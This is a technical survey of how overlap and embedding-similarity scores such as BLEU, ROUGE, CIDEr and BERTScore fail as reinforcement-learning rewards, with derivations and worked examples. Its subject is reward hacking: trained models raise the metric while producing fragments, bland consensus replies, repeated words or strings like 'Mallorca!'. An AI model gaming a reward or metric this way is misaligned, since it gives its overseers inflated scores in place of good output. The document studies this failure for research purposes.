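# Failure modes of n-gram and embedding-similarity rewards in text generation

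## Overlap and similarity scores as training rewards

Overlap and embedding-similarity rewards measure how closely machine-written text resembles a reference, which is a text that a person or another model wrote for the same input. Researchers in machine translation, summarisation and image captioning first devised such scores to compare finished systems. From the mid-2010s they also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that score highly. However, the score often rises while the text becomes bland, repetitive or ungrammatical. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, list evaluation metrics among the rewards in use and give Goodhart's law as a limitation: a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target.

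The generators in question are probability distributions. Given an input $x$ (a German sentence, a news article, a photograph), the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ the words before position $t$. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, call this conditional text generation and treat translation and summarisation as typical cases. In reinforcement learning, the same distribution is called the policy.

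### What next-word training leaves out

The usual way to train such a model is to show it an input with its reference $y^*$ and raise the probability of each reference word in turn. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{XE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, found two faults with cross-entropy training. First, the model learns to predict each word from a prefix that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier words. They called this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word creates a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes another odd word more likely, so errors accumulate. Second, the loss scores individual words and never the finished output, which is what people read and the field's metrics grade. Paulus,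 Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, added that an article has many acceptable summaries, but the cross-entropy loss makes no allowance for a paraphrase or a different order of sentences.

An earlier remedy for exposure bias, Data as Demonstrator, fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the update pushes the model towards writing "walk" twice.

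MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), the method of Ranzato and colleagues, has the model generate text from its own previous words and uses the output's BLEU or ROUGE score against the reference as the reward. Neither metric is differentiable, so MIXER uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992 that needs only the score, not its gradient. But REINFORCE needs a decent starting point. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random model almost never produces an output that scores well enough to learn from, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. MIXER therefore begins with cross-entropy training. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each output, keeps the cross-entropy loss for the rest, and extends the REINFORCE portion by two or three words at a time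 until it covers the whole output.

MIXER beat cross-entropy training by 3.2 points on news headlines, 3.0 on German–English subtitles of TED talks, and 1.4 on photo captions, in each case on the metric that had served as the reward. The gain did not always extend to a similar metric. A headline model trained with ROUGE as its reward reached a BLEU of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model trained without reinforcement learning. This early result hinted that the method improved the score used as the reward, and that any other improvement depended on what that score counted.

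### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, which IBM researchers designed for machine translation, counts n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each length $n$ it takes the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference, with a cap on repeats:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_y(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{r_j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_y(g)}$$

The sum runs over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the output $y$, and $r_j$ is the $j$-th reference. The cap is known as clipping. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain it as a guard against cheating: without it a system could repeat one safe phrase until the output had the right length. Precision alone would also favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies by a brevity penalty:

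$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

with $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the closest reference.

ROUGE is the usual family of scores in summarisation. ROUGE-N recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output, whereas precision is the share of the output's n-grams that appear in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. Recall alone does not penalise length, since extra words can only add matches, so many researchers report a score that balances recall and precision.

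A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the reference be "a man rides a brown horse on the beach" (nine words) and the output "a man on a horse on a beach" (eight words). All eight output words occur somewhere in the reference, so plain precision would be perfect. But the output has "a" three times against the reference's two, and "on" twice against one. Clipping removes one of each:

- BLEU's clipped unigram precision: $(2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 6/8 = 0.75$, for "a", "man", "on", "horse" and "beach".
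- ROUGE-1 recall: the same six matches over the nine reference words, $6/9 \approx 0.67$. The output lacks "rides", "brown" and "the".

Shuffling the output into "beach a on horse a man on a" changes neither figure. Only matches of longer n-grams reflect word order, but a short output may have none. The original output shares two of its seven bigrams with the reference and none of its trigrams, so $p_3 = 0$ and the full BLEU score is zero. This hardly matters on a large test set, because Papineni and colleagues add up matches and lengths over the whole corpus before dividing, but a reward has to grade one output at a time. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses BLEU to train chat models, smooths the counts so that a missing four-word match does not reduce the whole score to zero.

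*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) shows that if a translation is cut between every two adjacent words that do not match a reference bigram, the pieces can be put in any order without lowering the BLEU score. A translation with $k$ words and $b$ matching bigrams has $(k-b)!$ such orders. One 18-word sentence with ten matching bigrams has 40,320, nearly all of them gibberish. BLEU also gives no credit for a synonym that the references lack, and a missing name lowers the score no more than a missing "the". ROUGE-N can also give equal scores to sentences whose word order changes their meaning. In slides presenting the metric, Lin (2004) gives the reference "police killed the gunman" and notes that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" receive equal scores.

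BLEU still looked like an excellent stand-in for human judgement. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate Chinese–English translations by three systems and two human translators, and BLEU correlated with the monolingual raters' scores at 0.99. That correlation was between averages for whole systems, so it doesn't show whether raising a single sentence's score improves the sentence. BLEU's agreement with human judges also depended on which systems were compared. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU explained 87 per cent of the variance in human adequacy scores among six automatic systems of the same type, but 14 per cent once they included a seventh entry that English speakers had helped to edit. This entry came sixth by BLEU score, although human judges ranked it first. One of its sentences correctly used "will not attend", but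 BLEU gave the phrase no credit because the reference had "would boycott".

### CIDEr and SPICE

Captioning researchers wanted a score that cared more about "horse" than about "a". CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight that grows with its frequency in the caption and shrinks with its frequency across the dataset. In the notation of *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025), simplified slightly, n-gram $k$ in a caption $y$ has the weight

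$$g_k(y) = \frac{h_k(y)}{\sum_l h_l(y)} \, \log \frac{|I|}{|\{\text{images whose references contain } k\}|}$$

where $h_k(y)$ is the count of $k$ in $y$ and $|I|$ the number of images. The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector $g^n(y)$. CIDEr takes the cosine between the output's vector and that of each of the $m$ references, averages, and combines the lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(y) \cdot g^n(r_j)}{\|g^n(y)\|\,\|g^n(r_j)\|}, \qquad \text{CIDEr}(y) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\, \text{CIDEr}_n(y)$$

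*CIDEr* (2014), which introduced the metric, discounts words common to all images because they probably carry little visual information. This is reasonable for ranking captions, but it gives a word that appears in nearly every caption a weight near $\log 1 = 0$, so the articles and prepositions that make a sentence grammatical count for almost nothing as single words. The cosine also depends on the proportions of the counts and not on their size, so a caption repeated in full scores almost the same as the caption written once. A modified version, CIDEr-D, addresses this by adding clipping and a penalty on differences in length. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes it as a defence against gaming.

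SPICE compares facts instead of n-grams. A parser converts the output and the references into sets of facts, such as (horse), (horse, brown) and (man, ride, horse). The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over these facts, with synonyms counted as matches. SPICE handles paraphrase better than the other overlap scores, but anything the parser discards, including most of what makes a sentence grammatical, has no effect on the score.

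### Scores from embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a pretrained network (an encoder) assigns to a piece of text, such that texts with related meanings tend to get nearby vectors. BERTScore assigns one vector to each token, a word or piece of a word, in its context. It then matches every token with its nearest neighbour in the other text:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{y}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{y}_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

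Embedding similarity can give partial credit for matching "boycott" with "not attend". But the matching has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so several output tokens can match the same reference token. A wrong number or city may also have an embedding very close to the correct one's.

Sentence-embedding similarity is coarser. The encoder compresses each text into a single vector $e(\cdot)$, and the score is $\cos(e(y), e(r))$. Grammar, order and detail affect the score only by changing the vector, and how much they change it depends on the encoder's training.

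None of the six scores uses the input $x$. Each compares the output only with a reference, so a good answer that differs from the reference looks the same as a bad one. This is tolerable for translation, where the source sentence determines most of the content, but a single reference is less representative of the set of good outputs when the task leaves more freedom.

### From a score to a weight update

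The training algorithms in this literature share one loop:

1. Sample an output $y$ from the policy for a prompt $x$.
2. Score it against the reference to get the reward $r(y)$.
3. Subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward one would have expected anyway.
4. Adjust the weights to raise $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ if $r(y) - b$ is positive and to lower it if negative, in proportion to the difference.

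The loop climbs the expected reward because of a short identity. Since $\nabla p = p \,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

so the average over samples estimates the gradient without anyone having to differentiate $r$. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one and $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta] = b\,\nabla \sum_y p_\theta = 0$. It does make the estimate much less noisy. Every word of the output receives the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the score, and only many samples can sort out which words deserved it.

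REINFORCE is this loop in its simplest form. In MIXER a small linear regression predicts the baseline from the network's internal state at each word. Self-critical training does without the predictor. It runs the policy a second time, taking the most probable word at every step, and uses the score of that greedy output $\hat{y}$ as the baseline. Paulus and colleagues write the loss for a sampled output $y^s$ as

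$$L_{\mathrm{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

A sample gains probability only if it outscores what the model would have written by default.

Minimum risk training, which entered neural text generation through machine translation, draws a set $S$ of candidates and renormalises their probabilities within it, $Q(y) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ concentrates $Q$ on the likelier candidates. It then maximises the average reward under $Q$, written $\bar{r}_Q$. The gradient is $\alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r}_Q)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, in which $\bar{r}_Q$ acts as a baseline that follows from the objective and doesn't have to be added separately.

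Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chang and colleagues combined with BLEU, samples $K$ outputs per prompt and standardises their rewards within the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r(y_k) - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation within each group makes the scale of the metric irrelevant. A group with BLEU scores between 0.10 and 0.12 produces about as large a policy update as a group with scores between 0.1 and 0.5, even if the differences in the narrow group come only from incidental wording.

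Left alone, the loop pursues the reward wherever it leads. Paulus and colleagues expected trouble from this, since a system can raise ROUGE without becoming more readable, and they kept some cross-entropy training in the mix: $L = \gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\mathrm{XE}}$. The more common anchor today is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It charges the policy for each token to which it gives more probability than the starting model $p_0$ did:

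$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) - \beta \sum_t \big[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big]$$

The KL penalty is negative for tokens that have become less probable than under the starting model, but its average over the policy's own samples is never negative. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) applies the penalty token by token and adapts $\beta$ during training. (The paper prints the two logarithms in the opposite order, which taken literally would reward the policy for drifting from the starting model.) With a large $\beta$ the policy barely changes, and with $\beta = 0$ only the reward matters. For values in between, the ideal policy is a reweighted version of the starting model.

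### Four failures and how to measure them

Papers often report that training on overlap or similarity scores "degrades quality" or "reduces diversity". These phrases cover at least four different problems, and a system can have one without the others.

Bland output is text that would fit many prompts equally well. The standard example from dialogue is "I don't know", which is grammatical and not repetitive but has no content. The common automatic measure is distinct-n, which Ramamurthy and colleagues define as the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Researchers usually pool all of a system's outputs before counting. A system that answers 100 questions with "I don't know" has three different words among 300, a distinct-1 of 0.01. Distinct-n falls as outputs get longer, because common words recur in any long text, so comparisons are fair only at similar lengths. It is also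 an indirect measure, since a system could score well by attaching random rare words to every reply, and only a reader who sees the prompt can judge whether a reply is specific to it.

Repetition means the same word or phrase recurring within one output. It can be measured as the share of n-grams in that output that have already appeared in it. The caption "a man on a horse on a horse on a beach" has nine trigrams, of which three are repeats. Paulus and colleagues noticed that reference summaries in their two news datasets almost never contain the same trigram twice, so the natural benchmark for summaries of that kind is close to zero. Because of this, they also blocked repeated trigrams while the model was generating text. Blocking improves the text, but the repeated-trigram count then can't show whether training reduced repetition, since any system that uses the block will have no repeated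 trigrams however it was trained.

Detecting ungrammatical text calls for human ratings. In the translation evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues analysed, judges first saw the output alone and rated its fluency from 1 ("incomprehensible") to 5 ("flawless English"). They then saw a reference translation and rated the output's adequacy, or how much of the meaning it preserved, also from 1 to 5. Separate ratings matter because "I don't know" would get full marks for fluency even if it preserved none of the meaning. An automatic substitute for fluency ratings is perplexity under a separate language model, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Low perplexity suggests ordinary, well-formed language, but stock phrases also lower it, so a drop can mean better grammar or blander text.

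Sameness is a property of a set of outputs, which can be several samples for one prompt or outputs from different prompts or models. Self-BLEU measures it by scoring each output with BLEU against all the others as references and averaging the scores. A high value means that the outputs share much of their wording. Self-BLEU misses outputs that make the same point in different words, so some researchers instead average the cosine similarity between the outputs' embeddings. Outputs that are alike across prompts are usually bland, but samples for a single prompt can be alike without being bland. A captioner that gives the same precise, vivid description of a photograph every time has no variety, which may be fine for captioning but would be a defect if the task were to suggest a story idea.

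## Which text maximises expected similarity

A reference is only one of the texts that a person might have written for an input. Five people asked "what are you doing tonight?" may give five different answers, but a similarity reward compares the model's answer with whichever one is in the dataset. Over many updates, training therefore favours the output with the highest average similarity to all the answers people might have given, which can be an output that nobody would write.

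Let $q(r \mid x)$ be the probability that a person writes $r$ in response to $x$, and $s(y, r)$ the score of output $y$ against reference $r$. If training draws one reference at a time, the expected reward for a prompt is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \bar{s}(y), \qquad \bar{s}(y) = \sum_r q(r \mid x)\, s(y, r)$$

The averages $\bar{s}(y)$ do not depend on the policy. The expected reward is therefore linear in the policy's probabilities: it is a weighted average of fixed numbers, and the policy only sets the weights. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number when all the weight is on

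$$y^* = \arg\max_y \bar{s}(y)$$

The optimal policy produces a single text for each prompt, unless several texts tie for the highest expected similarity. In that case, it can divide its probability among them in any way.

Statisticians call $y^*$ the minimum Bayes risk choice because it has the lowest expected loss when the loss is dissimilarity. Translation researchers also use this rule without reinforcement learning, by sampling many translations from a trained model and keeping the one most similar, on average, to the others. The model's own samples serve as the references in this procedure, whereas the references in training come from people. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, quote an older description of the selected translation as a "consensus translation".

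Next-word training has a different optimum. Its expected loss is the entropy of $q$ plus the KL divergence from $q$ to the policy, so it is lowest when the policy equals $q$. With enough data and capacity, such a model would give the five answers as often as people do. (Chat models trained this way are nevertheless known for generic replies, which the expected-similarity argument does not explain.)

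Most datasets have only one reference for each prompt, and a model that memorised them all could earn a perfect reward by copying, but not on new prompts. When a model can't tell from the prompt which answer a person chose, the references for similar prompts act as repeated draws from $q$, and its best output is the consensus.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose people answer the question about tonight in five equally likely ways: "i am going to the cinema", "i am going to the gym", "i am cooking dinner", "i am meeting my sister" and "nothing much". Let the reward be unigram F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single words. If an output $y$ and a reference $r$ share $m$ words, the score is $2m/(|y| + |r|)$, where $|y|$ and $|r|$ are their lengths in words. A repeated word counts towards $m$ only as many times as it appears in the text with fewer copies of it.

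| Output | Cinema | Gym | Dinner | Sister | Nothing much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i am going to the cinema | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0 | 0.519 |
| i am cooking dinner | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.449 |
| i am meeting my sister | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.434 |
| nothing much | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| i am going to the | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.533 |
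| nothing much i am going to the gym | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.522 |
| i am going to the much | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.250 | 0.536 |

The cinema and gym replies tie for the highest average among the five human replies, at 0.519, but the fragment "i am going to the" averages 0.533. Dropping "cinema" lowers the score against the cinema reply by 0.091, but raises it by 0.076 against the gym reply, and slightly against the dinner and sister replies because the output is shorter. Adding "much" gives a partial match with the fifth reply and raises the average to 0.536, the highest any set of words can reach. Word order doesn't affect the score, so every arrangement of those six words scores the same.

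The score in this example has two separate faults: it averages over references, and it ignores grammar and word order. Because of the averaging, the words the replies share ("i am going to the") add more to the score than any particular destination. An output can stop there because unigram F1 does not measure whether the sentence is finished. If ungrammatical outputs scored zero, the fragment would lose, but averaging would still favour a compromise such as "Nothing much i am going to the gym", which is a natural enough answer and scores higher than all five originals. If only one reference were possible, there would be nothing to average, and both an exact copy and any scrambled version of it would get full marks.

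A policy that reproduced the human distribution exactly, giving each reply one fifth of the time, would earn only 0.424, less than a policy that always gives the cinema reply. Real metrics show the same pattern. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) used photographs with five human captions each and scored every caption against the other four. The human captions averaged a BLEU of 19.5 and a BERTScore of 0.55, while a captioning model reached 30.3 and 0.61 on the same test.

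The winning text is the one nearest the middle of the references, as the score measures distance, and it need not be bland in the everyday sense. "Nothing much" has the lowest average in the table because it shares no words with the other replies, and "i don't know" would score slightly lower, at 0.196. A stock phrase will win if many people answer with it, or if the score places it close to everything else.

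### The same calculation with embeddings

For embeddings, suppose each reply's vector has a part that all the replies share and a part of its own:

$$\mathbf{r}_i = 0.6\,\mathbf{u} + 0.8\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ and the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The shared direction might correspond to "an answer about someone's evening", and each $\mathbf{v}_i$ to one particular plan. Every $\mathbf{r}_i$ has length one, because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The cosine is 1 between a reply and itself and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ between two different replies, so a specific reply averages

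$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.36}{5} = 0.488$$

over the five references. A text whose embedding lies on the shared direction has a cosine of 0.6 with every one of them and averages 0.6. It never matches anything well, but it never does badly either.

The rule for when this happens is simple. Write $a$ for the shared component (0.6 here) and $p$ for the probability of one particular reply. The specific reply averages $a^2 + p(1 - a^2)$ and the vague text averages $a$, so being specific pays only if

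$$p > \frac{a}{1 + a}$$

With $a = 0.6$ the threshold is 0.375. Two equally likely replies clear it, whereas three do not.

As with the fragment, a still better output exists in principle. The average cosine equals the dot product of the output's vector with the mean of the reference vectors, so it is highest when the output points in the same direction as the mean. That direction has a small component from every plan, and its average cosine is 0.699. A text that mentioned going out, cooking and a sister might come close to it, depending on the encoder. As the number of possible replies grows, these components shrink and the best direction approaches $\mathbf{u}$. With 100 equally likely replies, the maximum average cosine is 0.605. Real embeddings are less tidy, and BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of its size.

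### Choosing by average similarity without training

Minimum Bayes risk selection is a fairly clean test of this account because it applies the rule to a fixed set of candidates, without policy updates. Müller and Sennrich sampled up to 100 translations per sentence and selected among them with BLEU, METEOR (a word-matching metric that accepts synonyms) or chrF (which compares runs of characters). The selected translations overused common words and underused rare ones, though less so than translations from beam search, the standard method of looking for the most probable output. The likely reason is that few samples contain any given rare word, so a candidate that uses one matches few of the others on that word.

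The choice of metric also affected output length. In German–French translation, the references averaged 20.2 tokens. Outputs selected with BLEU averaged 19.6 tokens, compared with 20.9 for a version of chrF that favours recall and 18.0 for one that favours precision. Selecting the text with the highest average score was thus enough to reproduce the metric's biases, even without reinforcement learning.

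Minimum Bayes risk selection, which favours the sample most similar to the others, can also reduce copying errors. When about 10 per cent of the training examples had the source sentence in place of a translation, beam search copied the source in about half of its outputs, while minimum Bayes risk selection did so in less than 10 per cent. An untranslated sentence may be highly probable, but it resembles few of the other samples.

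Dialogue is a harder case, since valid replies can differ in kind. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) used a language model to write 25 statements, 25 questions, 25 requests and 25 offers in reply to each of 1,000 conversations, then selected the reply with the highest average BERTScore against all 100. This was also the most central reply of its own kind in only 37 per cent of conversations, compared with 4 per cent for a random pick. The selection does find central replies, but the influence of other kinds often leads it to miss the one that best represents its own kind. In a customer-service example, the reply must, under the prompt, contain either repair steps or a warranty email, but not both. Selection with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, picks the one candidate that combines them.

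Caglayan and colleagues searched for a single sentence that would score well as the output for an entire test set, which is roughly the best a policy can do if it can't see its prompt. In a set of everyday English conversations, answering everything with "Where do you want to go?" reached a BLEU of 3.8, against 4.5 for a trained baseline and 6.2 for the best system. Its BERTScore was 0.225, against 0.289 for the best system. On one video-captioning dataset, "A man is playing" scored 30.6, against 47.9 for a strong model. The best systems still scored higher, so the metrics do reward attention to the prompt, but in dialogue that reward was small.

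### When a specific answer wins

The pull towards the middle depends on how widely the valid answers spread. *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2018) contrasts translation, where a sentence has relatively few good renderings, with conversation, where a message has far more possible replies. If one answer's probability is well above $a/(1+a)$, that answer is the optimum, which is what users of the reward want. This fits the results of Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), who trained translation models on several metrics by minimum risk training in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. On English–German, training with BLEU as the reward neither improved nor damaged the starting model, and training with BERTScore raised both BERTScore and BLEU by about 0.7 per cent. This is a weak test of the theory because they had already chosen the starting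 model for its BLEU score, and the candidates came from a beam search with 12 outputs, which would rarely contain anything odd.

Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, captioned a new photograph by finding the most similar training photographs, pooling their captions, and reusing the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. They expected diverse neighbours to give a generic caption and similar neighbours a specific one, because naming a car's colour helps if the colour is right and hurts if it is wrong. A companion paper, *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), presents generic captions as an advantage, since a caption that fits many similar images is less likely to include a false detail.

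Using several references at once can remove the averaging. If all five replies about tonight are available and the score takes the best match, "i am going to the cinema" gets an F1 of 1.000 and the fragment "i am going to the" gets 0.909. BLEU gives less protection against fragments because it pools the references, counting an n-gram as a match if any of them contains it. Against all five, both texts have perfect precision at every n-gram length. The fragment also escapes the brevity penalty because "i am meeting my sister" has five words too, so both texts score 1 even though the fragment is incomplete. CIDEr still averages over its references, so adding more only makes its measure of the consensus more accurate.

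The best guess also depends on how similarity falls with distance. In an example from Eikema and colleagues with numbers in two clusters, squared error puts the best guess at the mean, between the clusters, while a similarity that falls off quickly puts it in the middle of the larger cluster. One of their remedies therefore sets any similarity below a threshold to a small constant. With a threshold of 0.5 and a constant of zero in the F1 example, the complete reply, the cinema, averages 0.367, slightly above the fragment's 0.364.

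Extra weight on rare words has a related effect, because it shrinks the part that the references share. Take the captions "a red car" and "a blue car", and suppose that "a" has weight 0, "car" has weight 1 and each colour has weight $w$. The shared component is $a = 1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$. Naming a colour raises expected similarity if its probability exceeds 0.41 when $w = 1$, or 0.24 when $w = 3$. CIDEr also gives rare words more weight, and Devlin and colleagues found that selection with CIDEr gave more descriptive captions than selection with BLEU, such as "A hotel room with two beds and a table" where BLEU chose "A bedroom with a bed and a couch". Human judges did not like them any better, rating 26.5 per cent of the CIDEr choices at least as good as a human caption, against 27.6 per cent for BLEU.

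The fixed sentences that Caglayan and colleagues tested also did much worse on CIDEr. "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", used as the caption for every photograph in a test set, got 59 per cent of a strong model's BERTScore and 26 per cent of its BLEU but only 7 per cent of its CIDEr. Common words can still affect CIDEr a lot despite its weighting. When they replaced every "a" in a set of human captions with a placeholder, CIDEr fell from 0.896 to 0.490, about as much as when they replaced the same number of content words. The word "a" has almost no weight alone but is part of many longer n-grams. Replacing every "woman" with "man" lowered CIDEr by only 0.007.

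Some rewards measure similarity to a known target, so there is no need to average over possible targets. *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation* (2018) rewards a reply for its similarity to the message it answers. An exact copy of the message therefore earns a perfect score, and the paper excluded such copies when it compared similarity with human ratings.

### What a KL penalty changes

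With a KL penalty the objective is no longer linear, and the optimum is no longer a single text. For one prompt, with the prompt omitted from the notation, it is

$$J_\beta(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,\bar{s}(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model. Define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(\bar{s}(y)/\beta\big)$$

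The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $\log p_0(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $p^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They stress that the unpenalised objective would collapse onto the single best text even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their view the penalty keeps the model fluent and varied because it changes the target from a single text to a distribution.

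How much variety survives depends on $\beta$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same formula and concludes that the policy can't collapse, since every text that the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show why this is little comfort. For any two outputs,

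$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)} + \frac{\bar{s}(y_1) - \bar{s}(y_2)}{\beta}$$

so a difference in reward has an exponential effect on probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes one of two initially equal outputs about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

Suppose the starting model gives each of the five replies a probability of one fifth. If we consider only these replies, the best policy under the F1 reward is:

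| Reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i am going to the cinema | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| i am going to the gym | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| i am cooking dinner | 0.20 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| i am meeting my sister | 0.20 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| nothing much | 0.16 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

As the penalty weight $\beta$ falls, the policy loses variety before it loses grammar. Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to stop at "i am going to the" than to finish with "cinema". The fragment earns 0.013 more reward, so it becomes more likely than the complete reply only when $\beta$ falls below $0.013/\ln(10^6)$, or about 0.001. At $\beta = 0.01$ the policy has already lost three of the five replies, but it still writes complete sentences, so a reader who checked its outputs one at a time would find nothing wrong.

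Outputs with equal rewards, by contrast, keep the ratio they had in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the gym was 15 times as likely as the cinema in the starting model, it will be 15 times as likely under the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every good output to be likely, but the penalty only preserves an imbalance already in the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure to collapse comes from the expected reward, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it and needs careful tuning.

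GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that gives outputs above a reward threshold a bonus for being improbable under the starting model, which makes them all equally likely at the optimum. This would be a mistake with a reward that ignores word order, such as unigram F1, because the outputs above the threshold would include hundreds of scrambled sentences.

### Repetition needs another explanation

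Averaging over references does not by itself reward repeating a word. Under unigram F1, adding a second "going" to the fragment lowers the average from 0.533 to 0.486, because it lengthens the output and matches nothing new. When a score does not penalise extra words, repetition leaves it unchanged or even raises it.

Recall is the simplest case. A list of all 14 different words in the five replies has a recall of 1 against each reply, and repeating a word does not change the recall.

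A cosine between word counts can reward a caption for naming both possible colours and repeating "car". In the example of the two cars, if red and blue are equally likely, "car" and the colours have equal weight, and "a" has none, the caption "a car" averages 0.707 and "a red car" averages 0.750. "A red car a blue car" averages 0.866, the highest possible value, because it has two counts of "car" to one of each colour, the same proportions as the average reference. Averaging over the uncertain colour favours naming both, and the cosine favours saying "car" twice because it does not penalise the extra length.

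CIDEr-D clips the second "car", which reduces the score to 0.577 before the length penalty. Without the second "car", the words "car", "red" and "blue" still average 0.816 before that penalty, so clipping discourages the repetition but not the contradiction between "red" and "blue".

Other scores also fail to penalise some faults. BARTScore rates a text by the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to it or to the reference. When Yan and colleagues trained a German–English translator on it, the two most frequent outputs, both long strings of "Mallorca!", appeared as the translation of 278 test sentences. They also found suffixes that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its rating under the recall version of the score. Captions that break off mid-phrase and the repetitive output of SPICE-trained captioners likewise depend on faults that the score does not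 penalise, and the spread of the references is at most part of the cause.

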